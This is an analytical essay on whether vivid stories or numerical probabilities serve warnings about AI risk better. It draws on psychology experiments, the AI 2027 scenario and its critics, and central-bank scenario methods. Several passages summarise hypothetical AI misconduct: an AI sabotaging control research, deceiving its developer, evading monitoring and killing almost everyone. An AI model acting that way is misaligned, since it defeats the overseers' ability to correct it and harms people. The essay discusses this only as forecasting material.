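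The reviews disagree about attitudes, perhaps because some compared stories with brochures and others with tables of figures. On intentions, the reviews by Oschatz and Marker, by Zebregs and by Choi all favour narratives. Under the cost-loss rule, this could be good or bad. Suppose action is worthwhile when the risk is above 4%. If an official believes the risk is 10% but keeps putting off the decision, a story that strengthens the intention to act will improve the decision. The same story could lead to an expensive mistake if the official correctly believes the risk is 1%.

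The emotional tone of an anecdote may matter more than its detail. Musolff and colleagues had 1,500 people each rate four hypothetical companies after seeing an analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short supporting story. For two of the four, participants then learned that the recommendation was about a different company, so they should have ignored it. Their estimates for these two were still off by an average of 4.2 percentage points with a story and about 1 point without one. When the researchers used neutral stories instead, the difference disappeared. A calm account of how a danger would unfold may therefore persuade less than an emotional anecdote, but it should also distort people's estimates less if it turns out to be wrong.

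Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which worried them more throughout. However, the researchers varied the subject of the headlines and did not compare stories with probabilities, and they measured concern, which people can express without acting on it.

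### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

People who prefer stories sometimes argue that an expert who gives an honest number with a wide margin of error will look ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website.

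In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The range did not reduce trust in the people who had produced the figure. The verbal statement reduced it slightly, but not in the second experiment.

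Those figures described the past or present, whereas a warning is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) covers both kinds of figure. In spring 2020, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found a similarly small effect for projections of future deaths. In both studies, merely mentioning uncertainty reduced trust more than giving a range did. An expert who says that the risk from AI is "highly uncertain" may therefore lose more trust than one who says it is between 1% and 10%.

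AI forecasts are harder to present than these figures. AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk vary far more widely than the range Kerr's participants saw, and they vary because experts disagree, not because a single source has a wide margin of error. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) note in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* that people often react badly when experts disagree. For example, conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists.

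Gretton and Mastroianni, who work for the Canadian government, also describe evidence in favour of candour. When evidence emerged that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had said, trust fell less among people who had heard about the uncertainty from the start. In another experiment, about an invented micro-organism in tap water, people trusted the government marginally more when it described a potential risk and recommended precautions. These results are encouraging for anyone who has to warn about AI before experts agree, though people who trust a warning may not act on it.

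### Do these results hold for officials?

Most participants in this research were members of the public or students. Officials have more practice with forecasts, and acting on one may affect their budgets and careers. For *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues surveyed 231 US county emergency managers, asking them to imagine a seasonal forecast of a destructive flood that threatened a community of 1,000 homes.

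The researchers told some managers that "1 out of every 10 homes" could suffer severe damage, and others that there was "a 0.1 probability" that homes could. The managers then rated how likely they were to activate a costly emergency plan, from 1 to 7. In the "1 out of every 10" group, 68% chose 5 or higher, compared with 39% in the "0.1" group.

The format made more difference than the size of the danger. Among managers who read "9 out of every 10 homes", 69% chose 5 or higher, compared with 53% of those who read "0.9". A ninefold increase in the expected damage raised willingness to act by 1 percentage point in the first format and 14 in the second. At the lower level of risk, changing the format made a difference of 29 points.

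A careful reader might see a difference between the wordings that Wernstedt and colleagues treat as equivalent. "1 out of every 10 homes" suggests that the flood would damage about 100 homes, while "a 0.1 probability" could mean a 90% chance that no home is damaged. Some managers may have responded to this difference rather than misunderstood the number.

Another question gives clearer evidence that experience does not protect officials from the effects of wording. Managers chose between a certain result and a gamble, with 100 homes at risk. When the researchers described the certain result as saving exactly 25 homes, 65% chose it. When they described the same result as losing exactly 75, only 9% did.

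The managers surveyed were also more likely to worry about their jobs if they failed to act than if they responded to a false alarm. When asked to imagine that they had done nothing and the flood came, 64% were worried, compared with 18% when they imagined that they had acted and no flood came. Floods are a familiar part of a county emergency manager's job, so it is easy to assign blame for missing one. It would be much less clear who had failed to prevent an AI catastrophe.

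None of the managers read a story, so the survey can't show whether one would have moved them more than a number. They also made hypothetical choices, and made them alone. In practice, a group discussion might correct some of these errors. In an earlier survey by Wernstedt and Roberts, only two of 48 emergency managers in Oregon used seasonal climate forecasts to decide on action before the flood season. The managers who could use such forecasts had worked in groups to clarify their goals and link the forecasts to specific tasks.

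Numbers can also make officials more cautious. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information than those who read vague phrases. This caution could prevent a rash military raid, but it could also delay a response to a warning. Similar experiments with ministers and central bankers are rare, so there is little evidence of how the people with the most power respond.

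### When probabilities can't be known

Some writers argue that when nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign sound probabilities to them, people need a story to act at all. David Tuckett, a psychoanalyst at University College London, developed this idea after interviewing more than 50 fund managers in 2007. The managers had to trade shares without knowing what they would be worth, and they explained their decisions with stories about companies. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (2023), by Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, sets out the theory in full.

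According to the theory, people first look for a narrative that seems to explain the facts. They use it to imagine the outcome of each option, then notice how they feel about each outcome. They act when a narrative makes one option attractive enough to outweigh their doubts. Other people influence which narratives are available and which seem believable. If the theory is right, a probability of AI catastrophe would have little effect on its own, because it doesn't describe a future that people can imagine.

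In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and Mervyn King, the former Bank of England governor, argue that decision-makers should begin by asking "What is going on here?" and build the best account of the situation they can. They should then ask what could make that account wrong, and prefer plans that would still work if it were. Kay and King see invented probabilities as a distraction from this work. One of their examples is the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. President Obama's advisers gave widely different probabilities that bin Laden was in the house, and Obama concluded that the figures disguised how little anyone knew.

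Defenders of probability reply that the figures could still have helped. The disagreement didn't matter if the raid was worth its risks at any probability above 30%, since nearly all the estimates were higher, but it was a strong reason to wait if the raid was worth its risks only above 90%. They also point out that an official who refuses to give a probability still makes a judgement about it. An official who won't spend 2 to halve the chance of losing 100 is acting as though that chance were below 4%.

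Researchers can also score probabilities for one-off events. Graeber and colleagues used such a score to pay participants. Someone who said that a review was 70% likely to be positive had a 91% chance of winning $30 if it was positive and a 51% chance if it was negative. A person who believed 70% therefore expected a 79% chance of winning by saying so, but only 75% by saying 50% or 90%. Philip Tetlock and colleagues have used similar scores on hundreds of questions about world politics and found that some forecasters are consistently better than others. Kay and King's method has no equivalent score for judging whose account of a situation is better.

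But such scores are of little use for a rare catastrophe. Under the same rule, a year without one would give 99.99 points to a forecaster who had said 1% and 99 to one who had said 10%, so it would take a very long time to learn which to trust. Kay and King can fairly say that predicting next year's elections well does not show that anyone can judge the chance of human extinction. Tetlock's side can answer that people can still criticize and revise a poor estimate, whereas they may go on believing a convincing story because nobody has asked how likely it is.

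The two sides are partly answering different questions. Conviction narrative theory mainly describes how people decide, while the case for probabilities is about how they should decide. Both could be right if people act on stories but would act better if they also considered the probabilities.

The survey of emergency managers offers some evidence against the stronger claim that people can't act without a story. Most of those who read "1 out of every 10 homes" said they were fairly likely to activate an expensive plan, although nobody had described the flood to them. Tuckett could reply that they supplied the story themselves, since nearly four in five had seen flooding in their area within the past ten years. Few officials have comparable experience of an AI catastrophe. A much better test of whether they need a story would be to give them a probability, a causal narrative or both, and then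 ask them to commit part of a real budget.

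## How do stories distort probabilities?

A story that persuades an official to act may have strengthened a sound belief or led the official to overestimate the risk. The cost-loss rule depends on a good estimate of p, and psychologists have found several ways in which stories move estimates away from the evidence. Stories usually raise estimates but sometimes lower them, and stories in which nothing goes wrong can distort estimates in the same ways.

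### Added detail

The chance that an earthquake in California causes a deadly flood can't be higher than the chance of a deadly flood from any cause, because the second event includes the first. People often judge it to be higher, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the best-known example. It describes Linda, an outspoken woman who had joined anti-nuclear protests as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

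Their experiments with forecasts resemble warnings more closely. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The rest estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

Professionals did no better. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations at 0.47%. An official whose threshold for action was 0.3% would have acted on the second estimate but not the first.

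Causal links seem to account for much of the effect. Students read about a man picked at random from a health survey and judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Causal narratives also link events in this way, so they may lead readers into the same error. People made a similar mistake even when they could win money. In a dice game with a $25 prize, 65% of players bet on a sequence that contained a shorter, more probable sequence they could have chosen instead.

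One good objection to the Istanbul result is that nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the story corrected an omission, and 0.14% was the worse estimate. The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which was closer to the truth. The objection doesn't apply to the answers about Linda or the heart attack, because there the same person compared both statements.

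### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the others did. Carroll proposed that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind.

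In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. The effect is therefore less dependable than the first experiment suggests.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their estimates were no different from those of students who only imagined it. Picturing the outcome was enough to raise estimates, even without good reasons that would justify the increase. If officials respond in the same way, a causal narrative could raise their estimates even when its causal reasoning is poor.

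Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. In a later experiment, students tried to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it. Some AI dangers may have the same effect. Most people can picture an epidemic, but software that competently pursues the wrong goal is much harder to picture, and someone who tries and fails may conclude that it won't happen.

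### Splitting an event into parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such errors in 1994, which they called support theory. They argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

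Describing A as a list of its parts usually increases its total support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have forgotten. Suppose A has a support of 2 and B has 3, so people judge A to be 40% likely. If they then consider two parts of A separately, and each has a support of 1.5, A's total support rises to 3 and its judged probability to 50%, even though people have no new evidence.

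In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The true figure was above 90%, so in this case judging the causes separately made the estimate more accurate.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described a less helpful version of the effect among specialists in politics. He asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. The possible outcomes were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the exercise the total was higher, because the experts had found something plausible in each scenario.

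The effect was stronger among people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes were usually better forecasters, but they were also more willing to take each new story seriously. Tetlock could detect the error because he had asked about every outcome and could add up the probabilities, which an official who hears only one scenario can't do.

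### One path and many routes

If a story of AI catastrophe has six steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8⁶, or 26%. At 90% a step it is 53%, and at 70% it is 12%. Two advisers whose estimates differ by 20 percentage points at each step can therefore differ by a factor of more than four on the whole story.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also produce an estimate that is far too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. One surprise can't prove an estimate wrong, but this method is known to give low estimates when it ignores how success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably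 stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the later probabilities should be higher than the early ones. Similarly, an AI system that had already evaded its developer's monitoring would be more likely than an average system to manage the next step.

A catastrophe can also happen in many ways, just as different shocks can strike the same financial weakness. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The chance would be lower if the routes tended to occur together.

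Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more probable than one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure, even when the two are equally probable. A vivid story of AI catastrophe could therefore make listeners overestimate the probability of that path and underestimate the total risk.

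### *AI 2027*

The most widely read story of AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Nearly a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, later said he had read it.

The story begins in 2025 with AI agents that gradually improve. In 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and China steals one of its models. By the end of the year AI is far better than the best humans at every mental task. OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain carries on, robot factories multiply, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with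 a biological weapon. In the other OpenBrain slows down for a few months, and people survive, partly through luck.

Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, that the group tried to make the main points as likely as possible and accepted that most details would be wrong. They had to give the AI a specific goal, which they thought only about 10% or 20% likely. Many of them thought an AI that had taken control would be about as likely as not to kill everyone, though Lifland put the chance below 50%. If the two judgements were independent, even odds on the second would mean that these steps alone reduced the chance of the deadly ending to between 5% and 10% of what it would otherwise be.

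The authors' dates varied too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague set out their past estimates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). These are their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks:

| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
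|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The estimates then reversed direction, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of an AI that a leading developer would value more than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

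By publication, neither man's median was 2027. It was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, but a mode can be quite unlikely. If 2027 had a 15% chance and no other year had more than 12%, 2027 would be the mode but would still have an 85% chance of being wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the writer Scott Alexander, who also contributed to the scenario, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that progress would probably be slower.

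Alexander said another reason for keeping the date was that changing it would be annoying. Lifland recalled that moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. A forecaster can revise a number in seconds, but changing the year in this story would have meant revising a month-by-month plot and the title.

The story probably also included fewer extraordinary events than its authors should have expected, because critics could easily have mocked any particular one. Lifland gave the example of an event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the most likely development will never include it, but the chance of five years passing without it is only 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%.

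### Did readers take it for a forecast?

The *New York Times* headlined an interview with Kokotajlo "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", according to the transcript in Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). But Kokotajlo told the interviewer that the story was one scenario and that 2028 was more likely.

An article in the business magazine *Inc.*, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opened by reporting that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the story, the deaths come in 2030, and in only one of its two endings. The article then gave 2034 as his new date for superintelligence, which made his forecast seem to have moved by seven years, although his median for AGI, a less advanced kind of AI, had moved by less than three. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction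 of humanity* likewise reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

Lifland and colleagues found similar errors in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some reports implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Others compared the earlier forecast's most likely year with a new median, or presented a result based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's.

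The authors contributed to the confusion by putting a year in the title, calling the scenario a forecast and not displaying their medians prominently. They wrote two endings partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look too confident, but this did not make them look less confident about the date. They have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword.

Headlines are better evidence of how journalists understood the story than of how other readers did. Lifland's impression was that some people fixed on 2027 exactly, while many others sensibly concluded that powerful AI could come soon. He co-wrote the story, so he may be inclined to think well of its effects. A proper test would involve asking people for probabilities before and after they read it, and comparing their answers with those of people who had read only the authors' estimates.

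Experienced forecasters can also respond to the plot. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed its own, later dates to the project's research. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), one of its forecasters compared the story with real events. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program, and the company keeps a later model to itself. Anthropic had just reported that its Mythos model learned to find software flaws in much the same way, and had restricted access to it. The forecaster concluded that later parts of the story had become more likely.

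This could be sound reasoning or the conjunction fallacy. An early match is good evidence for a later event if both depend on the same cause, such as fast progress in programming, but poor evidence if they are linked mainly by the plot. The correct prediction about hacking provides little evidence about whether an AI would use a biological weapon. The forecaster admitted having no way to measure how many details were right, and a reader who looks for matches will find them more easily than misses. But the resulting change was modest, with the forecaster's median date for AI that could outperform the best human programmers moving from 2032 to 2031.

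### The model behind the date

The story came with statistical models, which made it look more rigorous than most fiction about AI. A computational physicist who writes as titotal found serious faults in the model for programming. The model tracked the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. In one version, which the forecasters gave a weight of about 40%, this length first doubled in four and a half months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

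Together, the doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ... months, a total that never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of any length, even a trillion years, in under four years, even if AI could at first manage only tasks that take a person a billionth of a second. Titotal also complained that the authors had chosen important figures by intuition and had not properly checked the curves against past data.

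Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, promised corrections and paid titotal $500, but they rejected the main conclusion. They argued that a model of something unprecedented has to include judgements that the data can't settle, and that theirs was still the best available. They defended faster doublings by saying that someone who can manage a very long project needs few new skills for one twice as long. They still thought AI might outperform human programmers by 2027. Lifland told Filan that he agreed with some of the technical objections but not with the claim that such work has little value.

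A model can usefully show its makers' reasoning, but readers may mistake it for independent support. Lifland said that the group mostly used its timeline models to explain judgements it had already made, and did not derive the story's date from them. A reader who saw the same year in the story and in a graph might have thought that two pieces of evidence agreed, when both came largely from the same people's intuition.

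It was also unclear whether the published dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects regulation to cause some delay would need later dates.

### When imagination corrects a mistake

These effects are harmful only if people start from a sensible estimate. Many people treat a small probability as zero, and a story can then improve their judgement. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a murder suspect's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

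They could well have been right. If one person in 100,000 would match by chance, a city of two million contains about 20 such people. A juror who hears only "one in 100,000" may not think of them.

Suppose an official overlooks a 5% risk of catastrophe, and action is justified when the risk exceeds 4%. A story that raises the official's estimate from zero to 8% overstates the risk but still leads to the right decision. If the true risk were 1%, the same estimate would prompt unjustified action. Nobody can tell whether the exaggeration helps without an independent estimate of the risk.

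Writing a story can also reveal that a hope is unrealistic. In a Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo recommends that people with a plan for AI, including those who expect to muddle through, work out step by step what would happen, because many plans then prove unworkable. He calls this "scenario scrutiny". He and his *AI 2027* co-authors tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem of control in two or three months, but could not produce one that seemed realistic.

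That is some evidence that a good outcome is difficult, but Carroll's results suggest caution. A few authors' failure to imagine a path may reflect the limits of their imaginations as much as the actual difficulty. By July 2026 the group had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they called the least bad plan they knew of.

### Reassuring stories

Stories in which AI causes no catastrophe deserve the same scrutiny. The best known is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. On this view, people can stay in control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and regulation.

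The essay argues with historical examples and has little plot, so it is less likely to mislead readers through invented detail. But a safe outcome also depends on several things going right, such as businesses adopting AI slowly, regulators keeping up, developers being able to correct their systems, and defences against misuse holding. If each of these four is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 66%. The remaining 34% is the chance that at least one fails, not the chance of catastrophe, since the world could survive many such failures. By the same reasoning, rejecting the plot of *AI 2027* does not show that AI is safe.

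Tversky and Kahneman's point about plans applies particularly well to reassuring accounts of AI. People tend to overestimate the chance of continued control, because it needs many likely things to keep happening, and to underestimate the chance of loss of control, because it could happen in many ways that are each unlikely.

The imagination effect should also work in both directions, as it did for Carter and Ford. A future in which AI resembles electricity is easy to picture because everyone has lived with electricity. The word "normal" makes that future sound more comfortable, but it covers everything from a slow improvement in office software to upheaval as great as the Industrial Revolution. Support theory suggests that people would judge the upheaval more likely if they saw it listed separately.

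There is real evidence that adoption is slow, but it distinguishes the two accounts less well than it may seem to. In a debate on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan said that AI was changing how people work much more slowly than predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the change was happening about as fast as he had predicted. Their accounts differ mainly about what happens after AI can do most AI research, so slow adoption before then fits both. Rapid progress in what models can do also doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about how quickly people use those abilities.

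Calm accounts can be as detailed as alarming ones. One scenario in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes a slowdown in AI progress. Political tension makes investors cautious, businesses gain less from AI than its makers promised, and funding for huge new computing centres dries up. Each cause makes the slowdown sound more likely, just as the Russian invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul. The less frightening ending is no reason to believe this story more readily.

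### Dangers outside the story

A vivid story may also lead people to neglect dangers it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested something similar in *Fault Trees* (1978) by asking people to estimate how often various faults would stop a car from starting. People given a full list of faults assigned about 8% to "all other problems". The researchers then gave a new group a list with several faults removed. Those faults now belonged under "all other problems", so the group should have assigned about 47% to that category, but it assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

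*AI 2027* describes one route in detail, in which a company races against China and is deceived by its own AI. If people respond as they did to the shortened list, they will give too little weight to everything the story leaves out, such as an epidemic someone starts with AI's help. Its authors hoped others would write rival scenarios, which would have reduced the problem, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

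In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, by contrast, headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people less concerned about AI's present harms. The two results are compatible because people can worry about several things at once, whereas probabilities have to add up to 100%. But officials have limited time and money, so they may still neglect one danger while they deal with another.

### When the date passes

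A story with dates can also damage the credibility of later warnings. In an interview Filan published in August 2026, Lifland said that Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If the year ended without AGI, many people would regard *AI 2027* as a false alarm, even though Kokotajlo, its lead author, had given that outcome about an 80% chance.

In January 2026, reporters treated an ordinary revision as a retreat, which shows how this could happen. The damage seems limited so far. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee eight months later, on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. But the date in the title had not yet passed, and an invitation to testify doesn't show that the senators believed him.

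Precise dates also let forecasters learn from their mistakes. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues compared their story with events and concluded that AI was progressing about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. They had been right about the growing use of AI in programming, but as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort. Their largest error was predicting a rise in public concern about AI, which a survey had not shown.

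They then compared actual progress with the story. They calculated that AI would be able to take over programming at a leading developer in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. They were assessing their own story, and the result depended on which measures they included. Still, nobody could make a similar calculation for *AI as Normal Technology*, because it predicts gradual change over decades and gives no earlier dates to check.

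## Can one warning carry both a story and a sound probability?

Stories can push probabilities away from the evidence, so a warning that contains both needs a check that they agree. The most developed check comes from economists who forecast growth and inflation for central banks. They compare a set of stories with a separate estimate of the risk, which they can base on many past recessions. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for AI catastrophe, so only part of the method applies.

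*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes a briefing that US Federal Reserve staff wrote for the interest-rate committee in December 2018. One chart showed several scenarios, including a recession that began in financial markets. Another showed a predictive distribution for economic growth. Neither chart showed how likely the financial recession was, or what might cause the very low growth at the bottom of the distribution.

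The staff had made the two charts with different tools. Their scenarios came from models of how the economy works, which can trace a chain of events but often underestimate how violently a crisis spreads. The distribution came from a statistical model that used indicators such as financial conditions. Such a model can show that the risk of a slump has risen, but not why.

### The dispute over fan charts

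In Britain, economists argued in public about which format to use. From 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, a central line surrounded by shaded bands that widen for later dates. The bands show how likely inflation is to be at various distances from the line.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He advised the Bank to replace its fan charts with alternative scenarios published alongside the central forecast, because the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and the public paid them little attention. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reports that the Bank accepted all twelve recommendations. The Bank's deputy governor Lombardelli (2025) argued in *Central bank communications and uncertainty* that fan charts also do little to explain how or why the economy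 might depart from the forecast.

Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, collected 28 responses, many from people who had worked at the Bank of England. Barwell argued that interest rates should depend on the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes, and that scenarios cannot show this average. Suppose that inflation will probably be 2% but could be 7%. The average is 3% if the chance of 7% is one in five, but 2.1% if it is one in fifty. An official who sees only the two scenarios can't tell which average applies.

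Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, thought that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number was even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. Kate Barker, another former member, was more willing to give up the charts. The committee had widened them during the financial crisis, but while Barker was a member it never seemed the right time to say that uncertainty had fallen. The charts also combined all kinds of uncertainty, which scenarios can separate.

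Aikman raised the problem of accountability. Anyone can check over many years whether inflation falls within each band of a fan chart as often as it should, but scenarios have no obvious equivalent test. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (2025), Aikman, Bidder and colleagues later tested the fan charts and found them fairly well calibrated for inflation but less so for growth. Statistical models did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

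One economist who did not contribute to the collection told its editors that the choice between fan charts and scenarios had mattered little. On this view, the Bank based its decisions before the recent jump in inflation on its judgements about the economy, and would have made the same decisions with either format.

The Bank of England began publishing scenarios in November 2025. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East was driving up energy prices, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented three scenarios and no central forecast. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in Scenarios A and B, and at over 6% in Scenario C, in which energy prices stayed high and wages and other prices rose in response. The Bank did not say in the report's overview how likely each scenario was.

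In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a current member of the rate-setting committee, defended both the fan chart and the central forecast. "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there," said Taylor, who suggested adding some guidance on probabilities to the scenarios. The three scenarios also varied energy prices and the response of wages and prices at the same time. Three levels of each give nine possible combinations, and the Bank had published only three.

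By November 2026 the Bank of England had returned to a central forecast, alongside one scenario with higher inflation and one with weaker demand. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month put inflation at around 5% by the middle of 2027, between the peaks in Scenarios B and C. Anyone who had dismissed Scenario C as too extreme to plan for would have been poorly prepared, though a single outcome can't show what probability that scenario deserved.

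### How Scenario Synthesis works

*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps both the stories and the probabilities and makes them agree. The method, called Scenario Synthesis, needs a baseline forecast, several stories about how events could turn out differently, and a reference predictive distribution from another source, such as a statistical model or a survey.

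The first step is to turn each story into a distribution, because a story usually comes with only one forecast. In December 2007, for example, the Federal Reserve's baseline forecast for growth in 2008 was 1.3%, and its forecast in a story about a credit crunch was −0.4%. The method treats −0.4% as the story's median, so growth must have a 50% chance of falling below it. It then changes the baseline as little as possible to make this true, which statisticians call entropic tilting. If p₀(y) is the baseline probability of an outcome y, the story's distribution is

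p₁(y) = k × e^(τ × s(y)) × p₀(y).

Here s(y) is 1 if growth is below −0.4% and 0 otherwise, τ sets the strength of the tilt, and k makes the probabilities add to one. In the baseline, the chance of growth below −0.4% was roughly 7%. Tilting therefore multiplies the probability of every outcome below −0.4% by about 7, and of every outcome above it by about 0.54.

Staying close to the baseline can give odd results. In the 2025 paper, the tilted distribution for the credit crunch still had a 15% chance of growth above 2%. Tilting also can't make an outcome possible if its baseline probability is zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If a baseline forecast for AI left out human extinction, every story tilted from it would leave out extinction too.

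The next step is to mix the distributions:

f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + α_J p_J(y).

The weights α are never negative and add up to one. The method chooses the weights that make the mixture f hardest to tell from the reference p. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from the mixture or from the reference, then shows it to an expert who knows both distributions. The expert works out the probability that it came from each. The score is the average probability that the expert assigns to the wrong source:

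π = ∫ f(y)p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy.

If the distributions are identical, the expert can be right no more than half the time, so the highest possible score is 0.5. The method maximises log π + ε × (log α₀ + … + log α_J), where ε is very small. The second term prevents two similar stories from swapping all their weight after a tiny change in the data. Adrian and colleagues also required the baseline to have at least as much weight as any story.

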